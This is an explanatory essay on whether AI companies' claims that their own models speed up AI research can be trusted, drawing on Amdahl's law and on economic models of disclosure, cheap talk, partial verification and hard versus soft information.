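# Can AI Developers' Claims of Faster Research Be Believed? Verifiability, Cheap Talk and Puffery

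## What does it mean to say that AI speeds up AI research?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, such as collecting data, inventing training methods, writing and debugging code, running experiments and interpreting the results. The companies that build the most advanced systems, including Anthropic and OpenAI, now use their own models for a good deal of this work, often before releasing them to the public. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with company researchers and outside experts. It found that the practice is real and widespread, but the participants disagreed about how much difference it makes and whether it will make much more.

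Research acceleration means that AI progress happens faster than it would have without AI's help in research. The most extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor with no people involved. Nobody claims to have achieved this yet. Companies claim something more modest, which is much harder to define.

### Four quantities

Someone at an AI company who says "AI has made us much faster" might have any of these in mind:

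- the share of the work that AI does, such as the fraction of new code that a model wrote
- uplift, which is how much faster or more productive a person is at given work with AI than without it
- the research output of the whole organisation
- the rate at which the company's models improve

A share measures how much of the work AI did, and we can't infer a speedup from it. If a model writes 90% of an engineer's code but she needs as long to check it as she would have needed to write it, her uplift is zero. Shares also depend on what is counted. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research put the AI-written share of merged code (code that enters the company's shared codebase) nearer to 50% than to 90%, but thought the figure would be closer to 90% if one counted every script that was any use to anyone, including those that run once. Anthropic has since tried to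 measure shares more carefully with an index. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it, the index grades work from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The index is a better measure of who does what, but it still doesn't measure speed.

Uplift measures how much faster people do a given set of tasks, but people with a fast new tool also take on different tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a batch of AI-written fixes that would have taken a human four years, by the supervising engineer's estimate. Presumably nobody would have spent four years on those fixes, so the company did not save that time. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives more ordinary examples from his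 own office, such as a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Uplift on tasks like these can be huge and still add almost nothing to research.

Research output depends on the whole process as well as on how fast each person works. Code has to pass review, experiments have to wait for chips, and someone has to decide which experiments are worth running. When Anthropic's staff began to push more code, human code review became a new bottleneck. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff put their own speed at up to 12 times normal. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because the answers took little effort and partly because a gain in one person's speed is not the same as a gain in the company's.

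### Amdahl's law

A calculation from computer science shows that a project can speed up much less than the individual tasks within it. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, 50 of them on tasks where AI can help. If AI makes those tasks 12 times faster, they take a little over 4 hours, while the rest of the work still takes 50. The project now takes about 54 hours, which makes it 1.85 times faster. If AI can help with 80 of the 100 hours, the project takes just under 27 hours and is 3.75 times faster.

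In general, if a fraction $p$ of the original time goes to tasks that become $s$ times faster, then

$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{s}}$$

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about machines with several processors. As $s$ grows without limit, the overall speedup approaches $1/(1-p)$, so the work that isn't sped up limits the total gain.

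| Share of original time that AI speeds up | Those tasks 2× faster | 12× faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11× | 1.22× | 1.25× |
| 50% | 1.33× | 1.85× | 2× |
| 80% | 1.67× | 3.75× | 5× |
| 95% | 1.90× | 7.74× | 20× |

It is easy to use the wrong number for $p$, which is the share of working time that the tasks took before AI. Companies tend to publish other shares. Suppose a developer announces that AI writes 80% of its code, and coding used to take half of a researcher's week. Then $p$ is at most about 0.4, and a twelvefold speedup on that part makes the work as a whole about 1.6 times faster. A reader who entered 0.8 would get 3.75 instead.

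Amdahl's law also has limits. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted hardware design, calculates that speeding up a fifth of the work 20-fold makes the whole 1.235 times as fast. But it warns that the equation counts only against a faulty extrapolation, not against broad productivity gains. Real workflows are not serial, and the accelerated fraction grows when AI also helps with debugging or checking.

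People also change the mix of work they do. If coding took half the time and each unit of research still needed a fixed amount of other work, as Amdahl's law assumes, total code output could at most double, however fast coding became. Anthropic reported eight times as much merged code per engineer, so the mix must have shifted, the lines of code must have become less valuable, or both.

Kwa estimated how an eightfold rise in code would affect research output. He used a standard economic model in which a researcher's output is code output to the power $\beta$ times all other output to the power $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of time that coding took before AI. If $\beta$ is one half and AI doesn't help with anything else, eight times the code gives $8^{0.5}$, or 2.83, times the research output per person. The result barely changes if code and other work are somewhat better or worse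 substitutes than in the model. But if each AI-assisted change takes about 1.8 times as many lines for the same function, the uplift drops to around 2.

The overall pace of R&D rises less than output per researcher, because research needs computing power ("compute") as well as people. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace is proportional to researcher speedup to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, a researcher speedup of 2.83 makes R&D 1.77 times as fast. One company could therefore see eight times the code, under three times the output per researcher and under twice the pace of R&D in the same quarter. Kwa presents the modelling as his own opinion, others at METR disagree with it, and the exponents are guesses. The order of the three figures, from largest to smallest, seems much more reliable than their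 exact values.

Much of the disagreement about the future is about whether $p$ will stay fixed. Toner and colleagues describe one camp that expects some tasks, such as devising whole research programmes, to resist automation, which would leave the ceiling in place. Another camp expects AI to take over those tasks too, which would matter because raising $p$ from 80% to 95% doubles the result, as the bottom rows of the table show. A third view, called the "expanding pie", is that researchers will keep finding new kinds of work that only people can do. The workshop concluded that new data may not settle the matter, because observers can disagree about whether a bottleneck will last or is a software problem that someone will soon fix.

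### From research to better models

More research output does not necessarily mean that models improve faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's capabilities as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. It defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. People and AI systems both contribute to the research that raises this efficiency.

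Faster research may not lead to faster progress, because ideas tend to get harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. If AI research is similar, some of AI's help only maintains the old pace. Shortages of data, or of compute for experiments, can offset more of it. So a company might double its research output, measure that correctly, and still see its models improve at the same rate as before. Models can also improve faster without any speedup in research, because the company bought more chips.

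### Faster than when, and because of what?

Every speedup is a ratio with a baseline as its denominator. The baseline can be historical, meaning an earlier period at the same company, or no-AI, meaning the company as it would be today if its researchers had no AI tools. A no-AI baseline has to be estimated because nobody can observe it.

Different baselines can give quite different answers. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the baseline ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae. Anthropic's staff already had chatbots then, and coding agents for the later part, so the comparison leaves out whatever AI was contributing at the start. METR also cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. The baseline can also change within a single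 document. *When AI builds itself* gives the eightfold rise in code once against the years 2021 to 2025 and once against 2024 alone. These comparisons differ because output per engineer had already begun to climb in 2025.

Attribution is the problem of saying how much of a speedup is due to AI. Frontier developers have also been adding staff and compute, which speed up research too. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, and by Greenblatt's exponent that growth alone would multiply effective research input by about 1.6 each year. He also sketches a case in which compute grows eightfold over two years while AI makes each researcher about 3.5 times as productive. R&D would then run about five times as fast as before, but AI would account for only a factor of two. A developer in that position could truthfully tell one audience that its progress is five times faster and another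 that AI has only doubled its progress.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates of the returns to research effort come from years when compute was growing rapidly, which makes it hard to separate the contributions of better software and more hardware. AI products also earn revenue that developers use to buy chips. By the definition of research acceleration above, progress from those chips does not count, because AI only helped to pay for the research.

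### Hard information, soft information and cheap talk

Suppose a developer has settled what it is measuring and against what. An outsider still has to decide whether to believe the figure, and economists, lawyers and accountants have useful words for the possibilities. (No developer said the sentences quoted in the next three paragraphs. They are inventions to fix the terms.)

Hard information is information that the receiver, or someone the receiver trusts, can check. For example, a developer might say, "We merged 41,000 code changes last quarter, and our auditor holds the log." Soft information is information the receiver cannot check, such as an impression, a private estimate or a figure without its data. A developer might say, "Our researchers feel about three times as productive as they did last year." Each claim has to be classified separately, because the log makes the number of changes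 hard information, but the inference that research runs twice as fast is still soft.

Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified, such as "Our unreleased model has doubled the pace of our research." That may well be true, but the speaker could have said "tripled" just as easily. The same estimate would not be cheap talk in a filing that carried penalties for falsehood, even if outsiders still could not see the data. Puffery is vaguer, as in "We are entering an extraordinary new era of discovery." Nobody could prove this false, and courts generally treat such praise or optimism as something no reasonable person relies on. The claim that research pace "doubled" is not puffery, because whether it did is a factual question about the company.

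In an attestation, an independent party examines the evidence for a claim and states whether the claim meets set criteria. A developer could then say, "An outside firm tested our records against published criteria and concluded that our figure of 1.6 is fairly stated." The public relies on the firm instead of checking the evidence itself. How far it should trust the firm depends on what the firm saw and was free to report. METR, for instance, saw internal data at Anthropic, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

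### Who wants the figure

People who plan for safety want to know how long they have. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the pace of progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) explains that governments have to decide what companies must report and where to set regulatory thresholds, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the present uncertainty an extreme planning challenge for them. Investors want to know which company is pulling ahead. A developer therefore has reasons to look fast to investors, customers and potential recruits, and Toner and colleagues note that companies may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investment.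 The same developer may prefer to look slow to regulators, to a public that worries about unemployment or runaway AI, and to rivals who might learn from the details. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions partly by saying that they kept a roadmap from other developers. A company's own safety policy can also give it a reason to look slow, if the policy attaches extra duties to a given level of acceleration. These incentives don't show that any particular figure is wrong. But a published figure reaches all of these audiences at once, and a developer that dislikes this can decline to publish one, which leaves outsiders to interpret its silence.

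## Why would silence be revealing if speedup figures could be checked?

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that if sellers can prove how good their products are, buyers should assume the worst about any seller who keeps quiet. This argument is known as unraveling. Sellers with the best news disclose it, which makes silence look worse, so sellers with slightly less good news disclose too, until only the worst stay silent. Both papers are about ordinary selling, but the argument carries over easily to AI developers that could prove their speedup figures.

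### Four developers

Suppose there are four developers, whose research runs at 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 times the pace it would have without AI. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. Outsiders know the four figures, but as far as they can tell, each developer is equally likely to have any of them. Every developer wants to look as fast as possible, and outsiders know that too.

If nobody publishes, outsiders' best guess about any developer's speedup is the average, 1.875. The developers at 3 and 2 would look better if they published, so they do. A silent developer must then be at 1 or 1.5, and the best guess about it drops to 1.25. The developer at 1.5 would look better than that if it published, so it does too. The remaining developer, at 1, gains nothing from either publishing or staying silent, because outsiders who see no figure conclude that it has no speedup.

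Anyone can reason through these rounds in advance, so outsiders could assume from the first day that a silent developer is a 1.

Grossman gives the example of a seller whose box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it. If he says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said that there were at least three. Likewise, the buyer can take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If speedup figures worked like this, a developer that announced "at least 1.5 times faster" would have a speedup of exactly 1.5 times.

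With many competing sellers, the result is fairly obvious, because good sellers want to set themselves apart from bad ones. Grossman was more interested in a monopolist with no past or future dealings with the buyer. Even this seller can't hide its quality by staying silent, because buyers can ask what a seller with a better product would have done. They don't need to have seen which sellers kept quiet before and how their products turned out. So we can also read the example as being about a single developer that might be in any of four positions, which is closer to the situation of an outsider assessing one company.

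In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about his product and earns more commission the more the buyer buys. He can conceal data but can't misreport them. Milgrom proves that the salesman discloses everything relevant in every sequential equilibrium, which here means roughly a stable pattern of behaviour in which the buyer takes each report seriously and acts on it in his own interest. This definition excludes another stable pattern, in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman therefore doesn't bother to make informative ones. Milgrom finds that pattern unreasonable because the buyer would be ignoring precise information that he knows to be true.

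His proof is short. Let $\theta$ be a developer's true speedup and $r$ its report, where saying nothing also counts as a report. A developer can always prove its figure, so it will never choose a report that makes it look slower than it is:

$$E[\theta \mid r] \ge \theta \quad \text{for every developer}$$

The left side is what outsiders believe after seeing the report. If they reason correctly, their beliefs are right on average across all developers. They can't be right on average if they overestimate some developers and underestimate none, so the two sides must be equal. Outsiders therefore end up with the true figure for every developer, including any that stayed silent. Milgrom calls the attitude that produces this result "extreme skepticism".

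### What the argument needs

The argument depends on five conditions:

- developers can prove true figures and can't get away with false ones
- proof costs nothing
- outsiders know that the developer has a figure
- outsiders draw the inference from silence
- outsiders know whether the developer wants to look fast or slow

A firm with decent news might keep quiet for two familiar reasons. Publishing may hurt it, or it may be able to pass for a firm that has no figures. Suppose publishing helps rivals, and this hurts a developer as much as if its speedup looked a full point lower. Then only the developer at 3 publishes, and the silent ones average 1.5. Or suppose publishing does no harm, but half of all developers have never measured their speedup. Developers at 1 and 1.5 can then stay silent and be mistaken for them, and silent developers average about 1.67. Grossman noted that his theorem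 fails when disclosure is costly.

The argument depends most on the condition about proof. If the developer at 1 can say "3" and nobody punishes it, the first step fails. The developer at 3 published its figure to separate itself from the others, but now they will all say "3" as well. Outsiders who hear "3" learn nothing and go on believing 1.875. Since the fastest developer can't leave the pool, the pool never shrinks and nobody else comes under pressure to speak. Silence then isn't bad news, because a silent developer has only passed up cheap talk, a statement that outsiders would have had no reason to believe.

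Some claims are hard to prove because of how they are worded. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". A patient can't check this, mainly because it doesn't specify what "best" means. The doctor could explain his work on ulcers in full, but the patient might first need four years of medical school to understand him. "AI has made us much faster" has both problems. It doesn't state the size of the speedup or the baseline, and a developer that supplied them might still have to share its experiment logs and teach outsiders how to interpret them.

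Grossman argued that if disclosure is free, no law needs to compel it, because a buyer who wants a specific fact can ask for it and treat a refusal as bad news. But he thought such a law might help when quality is so vague that buyers don't know what to ask, and he told readers to treat his policy conclusion with extreme caution. A speedup figure seems closer to the vague case. A developer asked for "your speedup" could honestly give several different answers, and a refusal might only mean that the company didn't think the question had a good answer.

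Grossman assumed that sellers tell the truth partly because he wanted to know what a disclosure law would add to a law against lying. His other reason was that if statements were easy to check, honest sellers would guarantee theirs, and buyers would treat any statement without a guarantee as no statement. Likewise, if AI developers could easily get a speedup figure confirmed, outsiders should read an unconfirmed claim of a threefold speedup as no speedup. That reading would be unfair where confirmation isn't available, because a developer that really had a threefold speedup could offer only an unconfirmed figure.

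Grossman also looked at sellers who can't prove their quality but can offer a warranty tied to a later event that both sides can observe. A lawyer may struggle to convey how good he is, but he can offer to take $10,000 if he wins and $1,000 if he loses. Buyers can then be suspicious of any seller who offers less than a full warranty. This works in the model because the chance of the event depends only on the seller's quality. A developer could similarly stake money on its next model reaching some score by some date, but it could also win the bet by adding chips or staff, so the stake would be better evidence of the company's overall pace than of AI's part in it.

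### Wanting to look slow

Suppose the same four developers all want to look slow, perhaps because they fear regulation. If nobody publishes, outsiders again assume that each developer's speedup is the average, 1.875. This time the developers at 1 and 1.5 look faster than they are, so they publish. The silent ones now average 2.5, so the developer at 2 publishes too. Only the developer at 3 is left, so outsiders should conclude that a silent developer is the fastest.

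The same silence means no speedup if a developer wants to look fast and the largest speedup if it wants to look slow, so outsiders can only use it if they know which the developer wants. Suppose they think each developer is equally likely to want either. Then the silent developers are those at 1 and 1.5 that want to look fast and those at 2 and 3 that want to look slow. Their average is 1.875, the same as outsiders' original estimate. So even though every developer could prove its figure for free, and half of them do, the silence of the other half doesn't change the estimate.

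A developer may want to look fast to some audiences and slow to others, which seems to be a serious problem for applying unraveling to AI companies, even if their claims could be verified. To interpret a developer's silence, an outsider would need to know which audience mattered more to it at the time, and companies have little reason to reveal that.

### Do people draw the inference?

Even when all the other conditions hold, silence is revealing only if the audience is suspicious of it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in the laboratory with a simple game in which a sender chooses whether to disclose private information and a receiver then acts on the disclosure or the silence. The experimenters also asked senders how they thought receivers would act, and asked receivers for their own beliefs.

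Unraveling was only partial. Senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information, although the theory predicts that they will disclose all but the very worst. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of senders who disclosed nothing. Senders who withheld more made choices consistent with how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. So they seem to have withheld information because they correctly expected receivers to be too trusting, rather than by mistake.

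The chain can stop one step early if enough outsiders are credulous. Suppose again that all four developers want to look fast, but that 60% of outsiders read nothing into silence and so think a silent developer is at 1.875. The other 40% assume the worst and think it is at 1, so the average belief is 1.525. A developer at 1.5 that cares about its average reputation will stay silent, because the truth would make it look slightly worse. The suspicious 40% then underestimate it, while the rest overestimate both silent developers.

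Receivers in the experiment were too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback", which suggests that people can learn to be suspicious if they repeatedly find out what silent senders were hiding. People who follow AI companies rarely get this feedback, because a developer's true speedup almost never becomes public. Investors and regulators have more at stake than laboratory subjects and may think harder, but they would still lack the practice that seems to make people good at interpreting silence.

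### When only some lies are possible

The cases so far assume that a developer can either prove its exact figure or say anything it likes. Real checks usually fall in between. Green and Laffont's *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986) introduced a model of this, in which the truth limits what someone can claim. For instance, a developer whose true speedup is 1.5 might be able to claim 2 but not 3.

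A common kind of partial check is a certificate with only coarse grades. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) discusses certifiable thresholds, where a claim to be above some level is credible if nobody below that level can make it. Suppose an auditor can certify only that a developer's speedup is at least 2. The developers at 2 and 3 both get the certificate, and outsiders estimate each one's speedup at 2.5. The developers at 1 and 1.5 stay silent, and outsiders estimate theirs at 1.25. The chain stops there. The developer at 3 would like to distinguish itself from the one at 2, and the developer at 1.5 from the one at 1, but the auditor's grades are too coarse.

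Now suppose that the auditor can catch large exaggerations but not small ones, perhaps because the no-AI baseline is only an estimate and a developer can shade it. Each developer can then tell the truth or claim the next figure up. If all of them want to look fast, they all exaggerate as far as they can:

| Published claim | Who makes it | What outsiders should believe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | the developers at 2 and 3 | 2.5 |
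| 2 | the developer at 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | the developer at 1 | 1 |

Three of the four claims are false, but outsiders who know how much developers can exaggerate still learn a lot from them. An honest developer is at a disadvantage here, because if one with a speedup of 2 told the truth, outsiders would discount its figure to 1.5.

False claims can even be useful to someone who sets rules. Suppose three developers have speedups of 1.5, 2 and 3, and a funder wants to support only those with a speedup of 2 or more. The developer at 1.5 can claim 2 but not 3, while the developer at 2 can claim 3. If the funder supports everyone who claims at least 2, the developer at 1.5 will claim 2 and get in. If it supports only those who claim 3, the developers at 2 and 3 will both make that claim, and the funder will get the group it wanted. No rule that relied on truthful reports could do this, because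 it would have to accept an honest claim of 2, which the developer at 1.5 can imitate.

This is surprising because a standard result in economics, the revelation principle, holds that when anyone can claim to be anything, whoever sets the rules does at least as well with a scheme in which everybody reports truthfully. Green and Laffont worked out when the principle still holds if claims can be partly checked, and *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) calls their answer the Nested Range Condition. In the setting of *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021), the principle holds if and only if the possible lies are transitive, meaning that if a 1.5 can pass for a 2 and a 2 can pass for a 3, then a 1.5 can pass for a 3. The funder's trick works because the possible lies in that case are not transitive. Without the principle, finding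 the best rules is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even when there are only two possible outcomes, such as funding and no funding.

*Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (2018) points out that a checker only needs to catch false reports that could benefit the person making them. If developers want to look fast, catching overstatement is enough. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* studies evidence of this kind, which people can hide but can't fabricate. Genuine logs of work that AI sped up would be an example, provided they establish a speedup. A developer with a speedup of 1.5 can't produce the logs of a developer with a speedup of 3, so the original chain runs all the way down to 1.

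The same logs don't help outsiders if developers want to look slow. A developer with a speedup of 3 can withhold most of its logs and appear to have a speedup of 1, and so can developers with speedups of 1.5 and 2. Outsiders can then only estimate the average, 1.875, whatever logs they see. Milgrom's model avoids this problem by assuming that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". To catch a developer understating its speedup, outsiders would need the same assurance, but it is much harder to confirm that no logs are missing than that the ones provided are genuine.

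## What can outsiders learn from a claim they cannot check?

In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, sellers can hide information but not lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with the other main approach, in which the speaker can say anything. That approach goes back to *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which found that a listener can still learn something from cheap talk, as long as the speaker wants to exaggerate only a little.

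### Why only coarse messages survive

In the model, a sender who knows some fact sends a message to a receiver, who then acts. Here the sender is a developer that knows its speedup, and the receiver is outsiders, whose action is to estimate that speedup. Outsiders want their estimate to be accurate, while the developer wants it to exceed the true speedup by a fixed amount $b$, called the bias.

Suppose a developer's speedup is between 1 (no speedup) and 3 (three times as fast), and outsiders consider every value in that range equally likely. If we rescale the range to run from 0 to 1, a bias of 0.05 corresponds to a difference of 0.1 in the speedup. A developer whose true speedup is 2 therefore wants outsiders to believe it is 2.1. It doesn't want them to believe 3, perhaps because it would then have to deliver results to match.

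Even this small bias makes exact figures useless. If outsiders believed whatever figure they heard, every developer would add 0.1 to its own. Outsiders would start subtracting 0.1, developers would add 0.2 to make up for it, and so on. But a few coarse words can keep their meanings, because moving up a word changes the outsiders' estimate by more than the developer wants. With $b = 0.05$ there can be at most three:

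| Message | Position on the scale | True speedup | What outsiders believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "some acceleration" | 0 to 0.133 | 1 to 1.27 | 1.13 |
| "significant acceleration" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 1.27 to 1.93 | 1.6 |
| "dramatic acceleration" | 0.467 to 1 | 1.93 to 3 | 2.47 |

A developer whose true figure is 1.8 wants outsiders to believe 1.9. If it says "significant", they will believe 1.6, which is 0.3 lower than it wants. If it says "dramatic", they will believe 2.47, which is 0.57 higher than it wants. Because "significant" brings them closer to 1.9, the developer truthfully says "significant".

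The cut-offs come from the developers on the borderline. Call the cut-offs $a_1, a_2$ and so on. Outsiders who hear a word estimate the midpoint of its interval. A developer exactly at $a_i$ must be indifferent between the words on either side, or its neighbours would switch words too. If both sides dislike errors in proportion to their square, the developer's ideal estimate, $a_i + b$, must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

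$$a_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_{i-1}+a_i}{2} + \frac{a_i+a_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

Rearranging gives

$$(a_{i+1} - a_i) = (a_i - a_{i-1}) + 4b$$

Each interval is therefore longer than the one before it by $4b$, which is 0.2 here. Three intervals of length $x$, $x + 0.2$ and $x + 0.4$ fill the scale when $x$ is 0.133. Four intervals would need more than $0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2$, but the scale's length is only 1. In general, $N$ words fit only if $2N(N-1)b < 1$. When $b$ is 0.25 or more, even two words don't fit, and outsiders learn nothing. A bias of 0.25 equals half a multiple, which is the bias of a developer at 2 that wants to pass for 2.5.

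Crawford and Sobel proved that messages take this partitioned form under much more general assumptions. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in their proof and gives a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

The strongest word, "dramatic", is also the vaguest. It covers more than half the scale, so a developer at 2 uses the same word as a developer at 3. If a developer says "2.7 times" instead, outsiders who can't check the figure should take it to mean no more than "dramatic".

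Outsiders can still learn a lot from three words. The words reduce the mean squared error of outsiders' estimate by 81%, so the typical error falls from about 0.58 of a multiple to 0.25. This is the best case. Outsiders might instead ignore all such talk, and then developers would have no reason to choose their words carefully.

The developer's bias hurts the developer too. Outsiders allow for the exaggeration, so on average they don't overestimate how fast developers are. The developer's average loss is the outsiders' average squared error plus $b^2$, so vagueness hurts both sides equally. A developer that didn't yet know its own speedup would therefore want outsiders to be able to check its future claims.

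### When a developer always wants to look faster

Outsiders could learn something from the three words because a slow developer wanted to look only slightly faster than it was. A more worrying developer wants outsiders to believe the highest possible figure, whatever the truth is. Developers like this will all say "dramatic", just as all four developers in the earlier example said "3" once nobody could catch them, and outsiders will learn nothing.

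Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, call such motives transparent because the listener knows exactly what the speaker wants. Salespeople on commission and politicians seeking election have such motives. They can't say anything useful about a single scale, but Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, showed that they can if they know about two or more things. They can make comparisons that raise the listener's opinion of one thing and lower the listener's opinion of another.

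Suppose a developer says, "Coding is much faster, choosing research directions is not." Each task's speedup is independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3, and the developer wants the sum of outsiders' two estimates to be as high as possible. Outsiders initially estimate both speedups at 2. If they take the sentence to mean only that coding has sped up more, they should raise their estimate for coding to 2.33 and lower their estimate for choosing directions to 1.67. The opposite sentence would swap these estimates. The sum is 4 in either case, so the developer gains nothing by lying.

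So outsiders can believe the comparison but not the words "much faster". Even if the developer told them exactly how far apart the two speedups are, outsiders' estimate of the sum would stay at 4. With more tasks, a developer whose gains add up can reveal nearly everything except the overall level, which is what most people want to know.

This also works if the developer cares more about one task than the other, as long as outsiders know by how much. Suppose it gains four times as much from looking fast at choosing directions as from looking fast at coding. Outsiders should then give less weight to a claim about choosing directions. If the developer says AI helps most with choosing directions, outsiders' estimate for that task rises only from 2 to 2.12, while their estimate for coding falls to 1.52. If it names coding instead, the estimate for coding rises to 2.48 and the estimate for choosing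 directions falls only to 1.88. The developer does equally well either way.

Whether a developer gains by saying which of two tasks AI speeds up more depends on what its audience rewards. In one of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's examples, a seller with two products tells a buyer which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3 because the buyer only needs to like one of them. In research, both tasks have to be done, so the one with the smaller speedup limits the overall gain. If each task took half of the total research time before AI, and outsiders who hear the comparison estimate speedups of 2.33 and 1.67, then the overall speedup is 1.94 by Amdahl's law, slightly less than the 2 they would have assumed from silence. A developer that wants its research as a whole to look fast may therefore prefer not to make the comparison, even though outsiders would believe it.

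Lipnowski and Ravid found that a speaker with transparent motives can also be believed if it makes its favourite claim less informative. In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, A and B. One is good and the other is bad, with equal odds either way. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if the lawmaker passes B, 1 if he passes A and 0 if he passes neither. He will pass a reform only if he is at least 75% sure it is good.

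Honest advice would not last, because a think tank that was believed would always recommend B. Instead, it recommends B whenever B is good, and also a third of the time when A is good. A recommendation of B then leaves the lawmaker 75% sure that B is good. He is then indifferent between passing B and not, and he passes it half the time. The think tank expects a payoff of 1 from either recommendation, so it has no reason to change this pattern. The lawmaker can trust a recommendation of A completely, because the think tank makes it only when A is good.

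Similarly, an AI developer might gain most from claiming that AI now chooses good research directions, and somewhat less from claiming that AI speeds up coding. Outsiders should then require more before they act on the claim about directions. But in the think tank example, with only one reform, neither the think tank nor its audience can do better than if the think tank had said nothing.

The think tank would do even better if it could commit in advance to a rule for its recommendations. It could keep the same pattern, but the lawmaker would now pass B every time the think tank recommended it, raising the think tank's average payoff from 1 to 1.67. Lipnowski and Ravid show that, in almost all cases with finitely many facts and actions, a speaker either gets its best possible outcome from cheap talk or would gain from such a commitment. So even a developer that only wants to look fast may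 have a selfish reason to give up some freedom over what it says.

Comparisons can mislead when the listener might reject every option. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who wants the listener to choose some project rather than none. For some values of choosing none, the adviser leans towards projects that look better once recommended, even when both would prefer another. A developer trying to keep a doubtful funder might likewise name the task where a speedup sounds most plausible.

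### What hard facts do for soft ones

A developer can also back up a soft claim with hard facts. It might have an auditor confirm the number of code changes it merged, then add its own view of how much those changes sped up research. *A Theory of Hard and Soft Information* (Bertomeu and Marinovic, 2016) studies this combination for companies that report to investors.

Their working paper *Certification vs. Credibility in the Presence of Soft Information* (2012) sets out such a model. A firm is worth $h + s$, where $h$ is hard information, which an outside party can certify for a fee, and $s$ is soft information, which nobody can certify. The manager knows both and wants to sell the firm for as much as possible. She can either have $h$ certified and report $s$ informally, or save the fee and informally report only the total. With some probability she has to tell the truth, because she is honest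 or because the firm's controls are good. Otherwise she can say what she likes about anything uncertified. Buyers know the probability but not which kind of manager they face, and they pay what they expect the firm to be worth.

The 2016 paper's main results are that relying only on soft disclosures tends to convey bad news, that unfavourable reports are more credible, and that misreporting is more likely when soft information accompanies hard information.

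A simplified example with 100 developers shows how all three can be true. Sixty have to tell the truth and 40 can lie. Half of each group have good soft news, worth +1, and half have bad soft news, worth −1. All 40 potential liars report good news, and so do 30 of the truthful developers. Of these 70 claims, 50 are true and 20 are false, so outsiders should value each at the average, 0.43, instead of 1. Outsiders can completely believe the other 30 developers, who report bad news, because all the potential liars report good news.

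Certification is worth most to developers whose claims outsiders discount. Say that the 70 with good news to report have their hard facts certified, while the 30 with bad news don't bother. Potential liars now make up 57% of the certified group, against 40% of all developers. Every uncertified developer is telling the truth, but the truth is bad news. (The split is less clean in the model, where the decision to certify also depends on $h$.)

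In an interview with Ian Chipman (2016), Marinovic concluded that people should be more wary of soft information from a firm that provides a lot of hard information. But a developer would not look more honest by leaving out the hard facts. An early draft, *Disclosure of Hard vs. Soft Information* (2011), explains that a glowing soft claim is even less credible, on average, when the manager has certified nothing, because a truthful manager with good soft news would usually have certified her hard facts as well. We should therefore be somewhat readier to believe "our research pace has doubled" when it accompanies an audited code count than when it appears alone, but the claim about pace is still soft.

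Bertomeu and Marinovic find that adding hard and soft information together makes all of it soft. A developer that publishes only the total can adjust the soft part to reach any figure it likes. A single "acceleration score" that combined audited code counts with staff estimates of the code's value would have this problem, even if every count were correct.

Some economists use "hard" differently. Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information*, apply it to information that is quantitative, easy to store and easy to pass on impersonally, so a figure like "2.5 times" would count as hard even if nobody had verified it.

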